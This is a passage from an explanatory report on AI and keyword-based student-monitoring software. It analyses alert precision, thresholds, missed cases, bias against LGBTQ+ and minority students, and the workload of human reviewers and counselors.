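The helpline models have the highest precision in their own test but by far the lowest at a realistic base rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them because their lower-risk calls also came from people contacting a crisis line, and those are harder to tell from high-risk calls than ordinary student writing, such as a history essay. The samples are also small. The test of the model reviewing Ash conversations included only six real cases, so its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

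Other models might do better than those in the table, since newer and larger ones exist, and a model with access to a student's earlier writing would have more information. But some writing is hard for every tool tried so far. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) compared general language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, with ready-made moderation filters at grading the severity of suicide risk. It used the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. No method scored above 0.33 on suicidal ideation, partly because passive thoughts of death are hard to distinguish from general distress. The moderation filters did best at recognizing suicide attempts, at about 0.72, but they put too many other posts in that category.

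Students who never mention suicide are even harder to find. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* tested language models on patients' descriptions of themselves. The best model ranked a patient at risk above a patient not at risk about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Combining signals and separating thresholds

Software can also require more than one signal before it alerts anyone. Suppose the hypothetical district has two detectors, each with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, whose errors are unrelated. Requiring both to flag a student would catch about 13 of the 20 real cases, with one false alarm. Requiring only one would catch 19, with about 200 false alarms.

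Real detectors often make the same mistakes. A grim poem is likely to set off both, and both will probably miss a student who uses coded language, so the gain is smaller than it would be if their errors were independent. Signals of different kinds should share fewer errors, which may be why the number of different kinds of earlier alert was the strongest predictor in the study of Bark's records. Waiting for several signals also takes time that a student in immediate danger may not have.

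Bloom and colleagues ran their word list first, then asked GPT-4o mini which of the flagged entries were genuine. With the list alone, the odds of an entry being flagged were 1.33 times as high for teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behavior as for those without. With both steps, they were 2.70 times as high, even though the model was unreliable on single entries.

Stamatis and colleagues had their reviewing model read each conversation four times. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, it flagged 576 at least once but only 258 at least three times. Requiring three flags would have cut the number clinicians had to read by more than half. They would still have seen all three conversations in which a user at risk of self-harm received no crisis resources, the measure the team cared about most.

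Gaggle screens student material in stages. In 2024–25, its software scanned nearly 6.9 billion items nationally, and people reviewed 8.7 million of them, about one in 800. Gaggle then sent districts 482,203 incidents, of which 26,855 led to emergency calls. The first threshold can be loose because reviewers remove most of the false alarms before a school sees them. But reviewers don't see items the software fails to flag, so the first threshold limits the sensitivity of the whole process.

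The alert level at which staff respond greatly affects a school's workload. In Wausau, Wisconsin, Gaggle recorded 1,189 violations, 489 items of questionable content and 51 possible student situations in 2018–19, according to the district's reply to Haskins (2019), in *Gaggle, Wausau*. Staff would have had 51 cases if they responded only to possible student situations, the most serious level, and 1,729 if they looked into everything.

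Self-harm and violence need separate thresholds because their base rates and consequences differ. If one student in the hypothetical district were planning an attack, software with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would still produce 100 false alarms, and fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be real. A missed attack could kill many people, which is a reason for a low threshold, but false alarms about violence can disrupt a whole school. On December 1, 2023, an alert about a student's email put Free State High School in Lawrence into a brief lockdown before officials determined that nobody had made a threat. A district can address both concerns with a low threshold for having a staff member read the message and a much higher one for locking the doors.

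### How many false alarms one real case is worth

Every threshold implies a judgment about how much worse it is to miss a student in danger than to disturb a harmless one. Writing the judgment down makes it easier to argue about. Let M be the harm of missing a real case, F the harm of a false alarm and p the probability that a particular alert is real. Sending the alert prevents an expected harm of p × M and causes an expected harm of (1 − p) × F. The two are equal at the break-even precision:

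break-even precision = F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, an alert is worth sending when it has at least a 2% chance (1 in 51) of being real. If a missed case is only five times as bad, the alert needs at least a 17% chance, and the product with 14% precision falls just short.

This version assumes that an alert always prevents the harm. If staff can help only a quarter of the students they reach, M counts for a quarter as much, and the break-even in the first example rises from 2% to about 7%. A district short of counselors should therefore set a higher threshold than one with plenty. Benjamin Boudreaux, who worked on the RAND study, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in a school that lacks counselors.

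People also disagree about how harmful a false alarm is. Chele Pierce, a counselor at a Vancouver high school, values even mistaken alerts as a chance to meet students she does not know. Bryn Foster, the sophomore sent to the principal's office over her short story, was glad the school was being careful but thought it could be "a bit much". The harm, F, is larger when the response is a search or a police visit than when a counselor talks to the student privately, and it grows as alerts accumulate and staff start to skim them.

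A district considering a looser setting should compare the break-even with the precision of the alerts that setting adds. The product's average precision can mislead because it includes cases the stricter setting would have found anyway. If the top and bottom rows of the first table describe the same software at two settings, moving to the looser one finds three more students at risk and adds about 400 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the extra alerts are real. Overall precision is still almost 4%, above a 2% break-even, but the extra alerts do more harm than good unless a missed case is at least 133 times as bad as a false alarm, which some districts may decide it is.

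### Estimating missed cases

To calculate sensitivity, someone has to look for real cases among the students the software did not flag. The most direct method is to draw a random sample of unflagged text and have trained readers judge it without knowing what the software decided.

This takes a lot of reading when cases are rare. If readers check n items and find no real case, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit of about 3 ÷ n for the true rate, with 95% confidence. Stamatis and colleagues found no conversation among their 600 in which Ash had failed to offer crisis resources to someone who needed them, so the failure rate was probably below 0.5%. In the hypothetical district, software with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate misses four at-risk students among the 9,884 it does not flag. Readers who checked a month of activity for 600 of those students would find none of the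 four about 78% of the time, and the resulting upper limit of 0.5% would still allow for as many as 49 missed students. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the district would have to read the activity of about 5,200 students, a major intrusion on people who had given no cause for concern.

Sampling more heavily just below the threshold makes better use of the readers' time, since missed cases are more likely there. Researchers then weight each group by its real size. If 500 students scored just under the threshold and readers found two real cases among 200 of them, the estimate for the group would be five. Missed cases among students with very low scores are still hard to estimate, because there are thousands of these students and even a tiny rate could add up to more than five cases.

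A second detector that works differently can search all the text for missed cases. Stamatis and colleagues used this method to check the safety classifier built into the chatbot Ash. Across 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the reviewing model had caught and the classifier had missed, although Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of them. This method gives only a minimum count of missed cases, since both detectors may miss the same ones. One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colors for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages.

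If a student typed nothing revealing, reading more text will not identify them, so researchers need a source outside the software, such as the hospital records described earlier or a confidential questionnaire. An outside team would save the software's alert records first, then ask students about recent suicidal thoughts and link their answers to the alerts through a code that the school does not hold. If 400 students reported seriously considering suicide in the past year and 60 of them had drawn a self-harm alert in that time, sensitivity for that group would be 15%, with a plausible range of about 12% to 19%. The survey would include all students who had seriously considered suicide because one limited to those in immediate danger would find too few to estimate sensitivity.

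Some students will hide their thoughts from a questionnaire too, so the true sensitivity could be lower. It would be indefensible for the team to find a suicidal child and do nothing, so it would also need a plan for anyone whose answers suggested immediate danger. It would have to tell students beforehand that it would break confidentiality in such cases, which may discourage some honest answers.

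## Checking which students are flagged more often

The hypothetical district's 1% false positive rate is an average across 10,000 students, so the software could wrongly flag some groups far more often than others. Disparate flagging is a difference between groups in how often the software flags their members, rightly or wrongly. It can arise because the software scans more of one group's activity, because it flags words or dialects that one group uses more, or because members of one group are in danger more often. How adults respond to alerts can then increase this difference or create another.

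### Two groups in one district

Suppose 1,000 of the district's students are LGBTQ+ (lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, queer or similar). Eight of them are at serious risk this month, and so are 12 of the other 9,000 students. The software has 80% sensitivity for both groups, but its false positive rate is 3% for LGBTQ+ students and 0.78% for everyone else. Across the district, it still flags 16 real cases and raises about 100 false alarms.

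| | LGBTQ+ students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| At serious risk | 8 | 12 |
| Real cases flagged, on average | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| False alarms | about 30 | about 70 |
| Precision | 18% | 12% |
| False positive rate | 3% | 0.78% |
| Share of the group flagged | 3.6% | 0.9% |

Alerts about LGBTQ+ students have higher precision, meaning that more of them are correct, but a safe LGBTQ+ student is almost four times as likely as another safe student to be wrongly flagged. Precision is higher for LGBTQ+ students only because their base rate is six times as high, which more than offsets the extra false alarms. A vendor that reported only precision could present the software as working best for LGBTQ+ students, even though safe students in that group are more likely to be flagged.

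Better tuning can't make all these numbers equal. The formula for precision can be rearranged to give:

false positive rate = sensitivity × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision)

If two groups have the same sensitivity and the same precision but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova made this argument in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), about scores that US courts use to predict reoffending. For both groups of students to have 14% precision, the false positive rate would have to be about 4% for LGBTQ+ students and 0.7% for the others. If both groups had a 1% false positive rate instead, precision would be 39% for LGBTQ+ students and 10% for the others. A district therefore has to decide whether it is more concerned about unequal precision or unequal false positive rates.

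The example is realistic in giving one group a higher base rate. In the CDC's 2023 survey of high school students, 41% of LGBTQ+ students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, compared with 13% of their peers. That is about a threefold difference, smaller than the sixfold difference in the example.

If one group of students really is at higher risk, more correct flags for that group are justified, and the higher risk may also explain some of the false ones. *Orwell's Classroom*, by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against such software, describes a 13-year-old transgender student whom Gaggle flagged for a class assignment about an earlier suicide attempt and the therapy that followed. School officials reacted as if the student were still in crisis, which was no longer true. Students in a group with more past crises will write more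 essays like that one. So a higher false positive rate is a reason to investigate the software, but it doesn't prove that the software is biased.

### Students with only a school device

Students who own a laptop can keep private searches off the school's computer, but those whose only computer belongs to the school do all their computer work on a device the school may monitor. THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021) reported that 71% of teachers told CDT in 2021 that their schools monitored school-issued devices, while 16% said the same of students' own devices. Monitoring of personal devices has since spread, but the gap remains. Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee's *Hand in Hand* (2025), the latest in the CDT survey series covered here, found that the shares were 90% and 29% among teachers at schools with monitoring in 2024–25.

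This difference in exposure can produce a large gap in false alarms even if the software treats every search alike. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless search in 10,000. A safe student who makes 100 searches a month on a school laptop then has about a 1% chance of a false alarm that month, and one who makes 300 has about a 3% chance, the rate for LGBTQ+ students in the example above.

Students' exposure to monitoring can also grow by accident. *Off Task* (Laird, Dwyer and Grant-Chapman, 2023) reported that 70% of students at monitored schools had charged a phone from a school device, and that Black and Hispanic students were more likely than white students to have done so. About half of the students who had charged a phone this way said the software then began copying content from it. They may be wrong about what the computer was doing, but a district can check by connecting a spare phone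 to a school laptop.

Exposure matters especially to students who are working out their identity, because they may have nowhere else private to look things up. Youth Today's *How the Rise of School Surveillance Software Affects LGBTQ Students* (2022) describes queer students who feel that their schools watch them at home and in class, now that so many students use district devices.

### Identity words on keyword lists

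A crude way to single out a group is to put its name on a list of alarming words. CDT's *Hidden Harms* reports that monitoring software has searched for terms such as "gay" and "lesbian", with the stated aim of keeping LGBTQ+ students safe. This makes some sense, because "gay" is a common insult and a school may want to know about bullying, but a word list can't distinguish the insult from a student's diary. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives the example of a student who types "am I gay" and whose teacher or parent then receives the phrase presented as a sign of danger.

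In September 2022 the Trevor Project, a charity that works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ+ young people, said it would return a $25,000 donation from Gaggle. Keierleber reports in *Trevor Project to Refund Donation From Student Surveillance Company* (2022) that the announcement came hours after his news outlet, The 74, published an article about the donation. Gaggle later stopped flagging words like "gay" and "lesbian". Downes reports in *Gaggle Drops LGBTQ Keywords from Student Surveillance Tool Following Bias Concerns* that the company attributed the change to greater acceptance of queer students in schools, rather than to any harm from flagging them. GoGuardian told EFF that it had also removed such terms.

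Deleting the words removes only one cause of false alarms. EFF found that monitoring tools still commonly flagged LGBTQ+ resources because the pages contained words like "sex" or "breasts". A health page for gay teenagers is likely to contain several such words. Removing "gay" from the list may also have caused the tools to miss some bullying. Neither company appears to have published flag rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how many false alarms it prevented or how much bullying went unflagged as a result.

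### What software learns from examples

Software that learns from labeled examples may have no word list to edit, and it can learn the same association without anyone intending it. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), by Dixon, Li and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit, examined a model that scored comments for "toxicity", trained on discussions among Wikipedia editors that people had labeled. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, because people often used it as an insult. A comment containing the word was therefore about six times as likely to be toxic as an average comment. The model learned to associate the word with toxicity and gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

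The team measured the problem by writing template sentences and swapping one identity word for another, so that any difference in the score had to come from the word. They then added harmless text containing the same identity words to the training data until those words no longer predicted toxicity. This reduced the bias, and the model's overall accuracy stayed about the same.

More data doesn't help if the people who label it make biased judgments. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), by Sap, Card and colleagues, found that models trained on widely used collections of labeled tweets were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Human labelers marked fewer tweets in African American English as offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. School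 vendors rely on human labelers too, so a district should ask who the labelers are and whether they know the dialects and slang its students use.

Large language models are better at using context, but researchers have found related biases in them. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Kezar and colleagues gave five models sentences in which LGBTQ+ people used slurs without meaning harm, often about themselves. The models did worst when the writer seemed to belong to the group the slur targets, with F1 scores no higher than 0.24. In a *Nature* paper the same year, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues asked models to judge speakers in an imaginary trial from statements in African American English or standard American English. The models convicted 69% of the speakers of African American English and 62% of the others, yet they expressed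 favorable views when asked about Black people directly. Auditors should therefore compare a model's decisions on matched pairs of texts, since asking it whether it is biased reveals little.

All four studies are about offensive language or imaginary trials, not suicide risk, and they include no model newer than 2024. They are most relevant to school alerts for profanity, bullying and threats. They give a district good reason to test its product for bias, but the district can't use them to predict the results.

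### What CDT asked students

Vendors and schools don't appear to have published flag rates by group, so most of the public evidence on unequal effects comes from CDT's surveys. In May and June 2022, CDT ran an online survey of 400 students in grades 9 to 12 about monitoring, and surveyed teachers and parents separately. CDT's *Survey Research on Parent, Student, and Teacher Experiences* (2022) gives the question wording and the numbers. Of the students, 348 said their school monitored students online. Of those, 78 identified as LGBTQ+ and 259 did not.

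CDT asked students which of several things had happened "to you or another student at your school" because of monitoring. One was outing, the disclosure of a person's sexual orientation or gender identity without consent. Thirteen percent of the students, and 29% of the LGBTQ+ students, said monitoring had outed them or another student at their school. The LGBTQ+ group included only 78 students, so its figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%.

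Laird and colleagues repeated the survey in the summer of 2023 with 1,029 students, using quotas and weights to match the national population. In 2024 CDT surveyed 1,316 students and recruited extra LGBTQ+ and Black students, which makes the comparisons in CDT's *Out of Step* (2025) more reliable. The table shows the share of students who said monitoring had outed them or another student. The 2022 figure for other students is calculated from the two beside it.

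| Survey | LGBTQ+ students at monitored schools | All students | LGBTQ+ students | Other students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 78 | 13% | 29% | about 9% |
| 2023 | not given | 19% | 29% | not given |
| 2024 | 296 | 12% | 18% | 10% |

The 2024 survey gives the best estimate of the gap, 8 points, though the true figure probably lies between 3 and 13. CDT surveyed 1,030 students in 2025, and Laird and colleagues concluded that outing was still a significant problem but had not become more common.

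These figures don't measure the share of LGBTQ+ students whom monitoring has outed. If one student's outing becomes known around a school, hundreds of classmates can truthfully answer yes. Students who aren't LGBTQ+ can't be outed, so nearly all their yes answers must be about somebody else. The gap between the groups therefore depends heavily on how many LGBTQ+ students each respondent knows.

The 2022 answers don't establish what share of LGBTQ+ students monitoring has outed. Suppose the share was 1%, with each student outed independently of the others. An LGBTQ+ student who would hear if any of 33 LGBTQ+ schoolmates were outed would have a 29% chance of answering yes, counting her own experience (1 − 0.99³⁴). Another student who would hear if any of nine LGBTQ+ schoolmates were outed would have a 9% chance (1 − 0.99⁹). Both numbers match the survey. But a share of 3% fits just as well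 if the first student would hear about only 10 LGBTQ+ schoolmates and the second about only three. To measure the share, CDT would have to ask students whether they had been outed themselves.

The same problem affects the figures for police contact. In 2022, 31% of LGBTQ+ students and 19% of others reported that they or another student had been contacted over concerns about a crime. CDT describes this as contact by law enforcement, but the question asked about "a police officer or other adult", so a vice principal asking about a threat would count. The 12-point gap could also plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 23 points. For 2024, CDT asked about law enforcement alone and published breakdowns for the groups that differed on each question. The only breakdown it published for police contact was by whether a student had been disciplined, so the difference for LGBTQ+ students may not have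 lasted.

The evidence on ordinary discipline is more consistent. In 2023, 65% of LGBTQ+ students said monitoring had got them or someone they knew into trouble, compared with 56% of other students. In 2024, the figures were 65% and 53%. These answers include trouble that happened to friends and classmates, and students may not know whether a teacher acted on an alert or on something else. But the gap appeared in two separate samples, and LGBTQ+ students hearing more about other people's trouble probably doesn't explain all of it.

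### Race: what is direct and what is inferred

There is little direct evidence on race. In the 2022 survey, 41% of white students, 48% of Black students and 55% of Hispanic students said monitoring had got them or another student into trouble. CDT marked the difference between white and Hispanic students as statistically significant, but not the one between white and Black students. It found no significant difference by race in reports of contact with a police officer or other adult about a crime, or with an adult about mental health. A survey of 348 students could easily miss a moderate difference, so these results don't rule one out.

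Even so, CDT lists Black and Hispanic students among those at greater risk of discipline, outing and police contact. It infers this from its earlier finding that they rely more on school devices, and so are monitored more. The inference is reasonable, since more searches mean more chances for a false alarm, but the survey's own results on police contact do not support it. EFF goes further and states as fact that monitoring has a greater negative impact on Black and Hispanic students. The argument from dialect is also indirect, because the researchers tested other software on other tasks.

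Districts could replace much of this inference with data. They already record each student's race and disability status for federal reporting, so they can count flags, false alarms and disciplinary actions by race or disability without asking students anything new. In Laird and colleagues' 2023 survey, 89% of students with a special education or disability plan said their school monitored them, compared with 78% of other students.

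### How a correct alert can out a student

Apart from survey answers, reporters and researchers have found individual cases of outing. The best documented are from Vancouver, Washington. Fortune (2025), in its version of Bryan and Lurye's investigation, reported that the software there alerted staff after a gay teenager wrote about homophobic parents in an online diary. According to The Independent, the records the district released show at least six students whose writing about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with gender dysphoria, may have outed them to school officials. That count is a minimum because it covers only the documents reporters obtained.

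For *Beyond the Screen*, Thakur, Grant-Chapman and Laird (2023) interviewed 20 parents whose children had faced consequences from monitoring. One ninth grader and his friends had received an email containing gay pornography without knowing what it was. The software flagged it, the school investigated, and other students found out, which outed the boy as gay. His parent called it "very traumatic". Another boy became withdrawn after school staff questioned him about searches for LGBTQ+ content. The interviews show how monitoring can out a student, but they can't show how often this happens because the researchers chose families who had had such experiences.

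A better filter might have prevented the harm in both boys' cases, but better filtering can't prevent every harm. When the school district in Durham, North Carolina, tested Gaggle, an LGBTQ+ advocate reported that an alert about self-harm had revealed a student's LGBTQ+ identity to their family, according to The Independent. If the student was in danger, the alert was a true positive and would count in the software's favor in measures of accuracy, despite any harm it caused.

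For example, a student writes that she wants to die because her parents would throw her out if they knew she was gay. The software correctly flags the sentence, and a counselor correctly decides to call home. When the parents ask what she wrote, the counselor reads it to them or forwards the alert. Even if she hadn't mentioned being gay, the browsing history that comes with a Beacon alert might include a page about coming out.

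Students and parents disagree about what a school should disclose. Seventy percent of LGBTQ+ students told CDT that if a school learns of a student's LGBTQ+ identity through monitoring, it should tell nobody. Only 47% thought it appropriate to tell parents about a possible mental health crisis, compared with 63% of other students. In CDT's 2022 survey, 26% of parents wanted the school to tell them if monitoring suggested that their child was LGBTQ+, while 11% of students thought a school should do so. A school can often tell parents that their child is in danger, and how to keep her safe that night, without repeating the passage that explains why. Staff need to decide what to share before the first alert, because it is hard for a counselor to do so while on the phone with a frightened parent.

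Outing also affects where a district should set its threshold. In the earlier example, a missed case was 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, and staff could help a quarter of the students they reached, so an alert needed about a 7% chance of being real. Suppose a false alarm is three times as harmful for an LGBTQ+ student because it may out her. Alerts about LGBTQ+ students then need a precision of 3 ÷ (3 + 12.5), or 19%, to break even. Their actual precision is 18%, just short of that, while alerts about other students are less precise, at 12%, but well above the 7% they need. The calculation also overstates the software's benefit, because it assumes that correct alerts do no harm.

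### What an audit has to measure

In October 2021 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Gaggle, Bark, GoGuardian and Securly about their use of algorithms to monitor students. The senators' concerns included bias and harm to students' mental health (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Markey, Blumenthal Raise Concerns About Discriminatory Bias in EdTech Student Surveillance*, 2021). In March 2022 Warren and Markey published their findings in *Constant Surveillance*, which concluded that none of the four companies had taken steps to find out whether its product disproportionately targeted students from marginalized groups. That August, nonprofit groups told the US Department of Education that it needed to address the unequal harms of this monitoring (THE Journal, *Nonprofit Groups Say ED Must Address Inequitable Harms of Student Online Activity*,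 2022).

A vendor that doesn't know its users' race or sexuality can't compare groups in its records, but it can still run matched sentences through its software, as Dixon and colleagues did in 2018. Missing demographic data is therefore a poor reason not to test. Vendors and districts need to work together to compare real students, because the vendor knows what it scanned, while the district knows who the students are and what happened to them.

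An overall gap in flags between groups could have several causes, each calling for a different remedy. A district might limit monitoring to school hours if it finds unequal exposure, but it needs to retrain its staff if it finds unequal punishment. An audit should therefore report each of these measures by group, along with the number of students it is based on.

| Measure for each group | What a difference would suggest |
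|---|---|
| Items scanned per student | The software watches one group more |
| False alarms per 10,000 harmless items | The software reacts to how one group writes |
| Base rate, from a confidential survey or health records | One group is at higher risk |
| False positive rate per student | Safe students in one group bear more of the mistakes |
| Sensitivity | The software protects one group less well |
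| Precision | Alerts about one group are less informative |
| Calls home, discipline and police contact per 100 similar alerts | Adults respond to one group differently |

If a district can publish only a few of these figures, it should choose the base rate, the false positive rate and sensitivity, because readers can calculate precision from them. Readers who knew only the precision figures, 18% and 12%, could not tell that safe LGBTQ+ students draw nearly four times as many false alarms.

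Sensitivity will be the hardest to measure. In the example, only eight LGBTQ+ students are at risk, and if the software flags six of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. To narrow that range, districts would have to pool several years of data or combine their data with other districts'. The false positive rate is much easier to measure. With 30 false alarms among the 992 students not at risk, it is between about 2% and 4%, clearly above the rate for everyone else.

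### Auditing without recording students' sexuality

An audit by race can use existing records, but listing which students are LGBTQ+ would create the danger the audit is meant to reduce. Guessing students' identities from their writing would be worse, because some guesses would be wrong and the district would still have a list.

An auditor can test the software with matched sentences, without using student data. The auditor logs into a test account and enters several hundred harmless passages in two versions. For example, "my girlfriend and I argued" could come from a fictional boy and, in the LGBTQ+ version, a fictional girl, or the same message could appear in two dialects, written by people who speak them. Most pairs will get the same result, so the auditor compares the pairs in which only one version is flagged. If the software flags only the LGBTQ+ version in 20 pairs and only the other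 version in four, a split that lopsided would happen by chance about once in 650 tests. This method isolates how the software reacts to words, but it can't measure students' exposure to monitoring or how adults respond to flags.

For those, an outside research team could add an optional question about identity to the confidential questionnaire described earlier. The team would give the district only totals, withhold any total small enough to identify someone, and afterwards destroy the code that links answers to alerts. Before then, a court could still demand the records or a hacker could steal them, and students who know this may skip the question.

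A safer design avoids linking anything to a name. The team gives an anonymous form to students whose alerts turned out to be false alarms, and the same form to a random sample of all students. Suppose 30% of the first group and 10% of the second say they are LGBTQ+. When false alarms and real cases are both rare, the ratio of the two groups' false positive rates is approximately:

(0.30 ÷ 0.70) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) = 3.9

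That lets the team detect the fourfold gap without anyone recording a student's identity. It leaves out students whom staff never told about a dismissed alert, unless the team can reach them too.

Randomized response, a method the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, can protect students further. In one version, each student privately flips a coin before answering whether she is LGBTQ+. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she flips again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. A yes on her form doesn't prove that she is LGBTQ+, because about a quarter of all students will answer yes by chance. The team can still estimate the true share by doubling the percentage of yes answers and subtracting 50 points. If 40% answer yes, about 30% are LGBTQ+.

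The drawback is lower statistical precision. With 100 students, the estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 19 points, and with 1,000 students, about 6 points. The example district would take most of a school year to produce 1,000 false alarms, so a small district would need to run the audit jointly with neighboring districts.

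## Staffing human review

What happens to a student the software flags depends on the people who review the flag. Some reviewers work for the vendor and others for the school, and the two groups have different information.

### What vendor and school reviewers can see

A vendor's reviewer reads the flagged passage and some of the text around it, usually without knowing who wrote it. That is often enough to recognize a song lyric or a suicide note, and one team can review flags day and night for hundreds of districts. But the reviewer can't talk to the student and won't know that her English class is reading a novel about suicide. A school counselor can talk to her and find out what her class is reading. Vendor review is therefore useful for removing obvious false alarms and spotting emergencies, while the school has to establish what the student meant and what help she needs.

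O'Daffer and colleagues found that six of the fourteen companies advertise a human review team. They list Gaggle among the eight without one and warn that such companies may send more false alarms. Gaggle's listing is almost certainly a mistake. Its *Student Trust and Privacy Center* describes two rounds of human review, and the company described the same process to US senators in 2021. Durst's *Remote Content Reviewers* shared an advertisement for Gaggle reviewers in August 2024, two months after the researchers finished collecting website text. The count should therefore be at least seven.

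A company with a review team may still send schools alerts that nobody has read. Gaggle says a person checks every flagged item before the school gets an alert. GoGuardian's optional review covers only Active Planning cases and doesn't hold back the first email to staff. A district comparing products should ask what share of alerts a person reads before the school receives them.

### Gaggle's moderators

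Most of Gaggle's reviewers are contractors. *Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives* (Keierleber, 2022), which draws on interviews with eight former moderators, reports that the company had as many as 600 contractors at a time and about two dozen employees. Hundreds of contractors earned $10 an hour on month-to-month contracts. None of the moderators interviewed had experience in school safety, security or mental health, and they described their training as a slideshow and an online quiz. Contractors decided which items to pass to the employees, who looked more closely and contacted schools.

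Moderators faced pressure to review 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. A Gaggle job advertisement reproduced in Rat Race Rebellion's *EXTRA CASH* lists a minimum of 275 an hour. One former contractor said the pace left too little time to review long, sensitive chats between students, so he was relieved to get trivial items he could clear quickly. Megan Waskiewicz, who sometimes worked from the bleachers at her children's basketball games, admitted to "sort of half-assing it".

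Gaggle's spokeswoman replied that contractors do only the "very, very first pass" and send on anything doubtful. A first pass can be quick if contractors really do send on anything doubtful, because most flagged items are harmless (99%, according to one former contractor). But the second reviewer sees only what the contractor passes on, so nobody will catch an item the contractor wrongly dismisses. Gaggle had told the senators about its "highly trained content review team" without mentioning the contractors.

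Former workers who agree to talk to a reporter may be less satisfied than most, and several of the eight still thought their work had protected children. Conditions have also changed. Durst reported pay of $15 an hour in 2024, and a more recent listing, Remotive's *[Hiring] Content Moderator @Gaggle Net*, requires experience in education, crisis management or a related field. Contractors still get no benefits, and Gaggle still tracks their output, though the listing gives no hourly target.

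Slower reading would not cost much. At 300 items an hour, the 8.7 million items that people reviewed for Gaggle in 2024–25 would take 29,000 hours. At $15 an hour, that is $435,000, or about 7 cents for each of roughly 6 million students. Tripling the time to 36 seconds an item would add about 15 cents per student, and Gaggle told the senators that its annual fee was typically less than $6 per student. The estimate leaves out supervision, second reviewers and overheads, but even if these doubled the extra cost, it would still be small.

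### Counselors and night calls

The American School Counselor Association (ASCA, 2026) reported a national average of 371 students per counselor in 2024–25. That is the lowest since it began tracking in 1986, but well above the 250 it recommends. In states that report the levels separately, high schools had between 195 and 224 students per counselor, while elementary and middle schools had between 571 and 694. A district that monitors young children, like the one in Delaware, therefore generates alerts in the schools with the fewest counselors per student.

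About two-thirds of Gaggle's alerts come between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., according to its letter to the senators, so about a third come when most counselors are off duty. Ten of the fourteen companies say they have staff on call after hours, but someone local still has to reach the child. Gaggle's letter quotes an assistant superintendent who remembered phoning a family at one in the morning.

In 2020–21 Gaggle made 20,085 emergency phone calls to about 1,500 districts, or roughly 13 each. If a third came outside working hours, the average district received four or five of these after-hours calls that year. Answering them is little work, but nobody can predict when they will come, so someone has to be available every night. The RAND researchers wrote in TIME that many schools send weekend and holiday alerts straight to the police because they have no staff on hand.

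School staff describe very different daytime workloads from alerts. In Neosho, Talmage Clubbs said alerts took about a quarter of his working hours and a third of other counselors' time, according to Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024), which summarizes a New York Times investigation. One administrator arrived at work to find 26 alerts from students researching suicide for a class. A counselor in Vancouver, Washington, reported only three or four alerts a month, in the version of the investigation that The Hechinger Report published.

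New Franklin, a Missouri district of about 400 students, is at the other extreme. Bark has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts there since 2022, according to The Pitch. Even 200,000 alerts over three years would be about 180 a day. Staff prioritize certain students who have set off potentially serious alerts before.

Some alerts lead to conversations that staff are glad to have. Tracy Clements received an alert while EdSurge was interviewing her for an article that GoGuardian sponsored, and said a school counselor would see the student that day to ask what was wrong. In Highline, Washington, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages knowing that a staff member would read them. Susan Enfield, then the superintendent, saw this as a request for help.

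### How many hours alerts take

In the hypothetical district of 10,000 students, software with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate sends about 116 alerts a month. Suppose reading the context, finding and talking to the student, and recording the outcome takes 45 minutes per alert. Reviewing them all would take 87 hours a month, about half of a full-time post. The product that a vendor could call "95% accurate" sends 518 alerts, which would take 388 hours, or more than two full-time posts. It finds only three more students at risk.

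The load is heavier than half a post suggests, because counselors spend only part of their day with students. Australian counselors surveyed in *School Counselors’ Perspectives of a Web-Based Stepped Care Mental Health Service* averaged five individual sessions a day. If each alert displaces one session, 116 alerts take up 23 days of sessions, more than one counselor has in a typical month.

The 45-minute figure is also an average of very different cases. If a false alarm takes 10 minutes and a real case takes three hours, reviewing the first product's alerts takes about 65 hours a month and reviewing the second's takes about 140. 48 of the first product's 65 hours go to helping students at risk, which is the work the district wanted the software to create. A district should time false alarms and real cases separately before deciding that alerts waste its counselors' time.

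At the national average ratio, the hypothetical district would have 27 counselors, and each would get about four alerts a month, close to the Vancouver counselor's load. Neosho's load is much heavier. It has less than half as many students as the hypothetical district and would have about 13 counselors at the same ratio. A third of their time would equal roughly four full-time posts. Clubbs may have been counting the counseling that follows an alert, and Beacon also sends alerts for less urgent categories such as Help & Support, which could explain some of the difference.

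### Why alerts pile up

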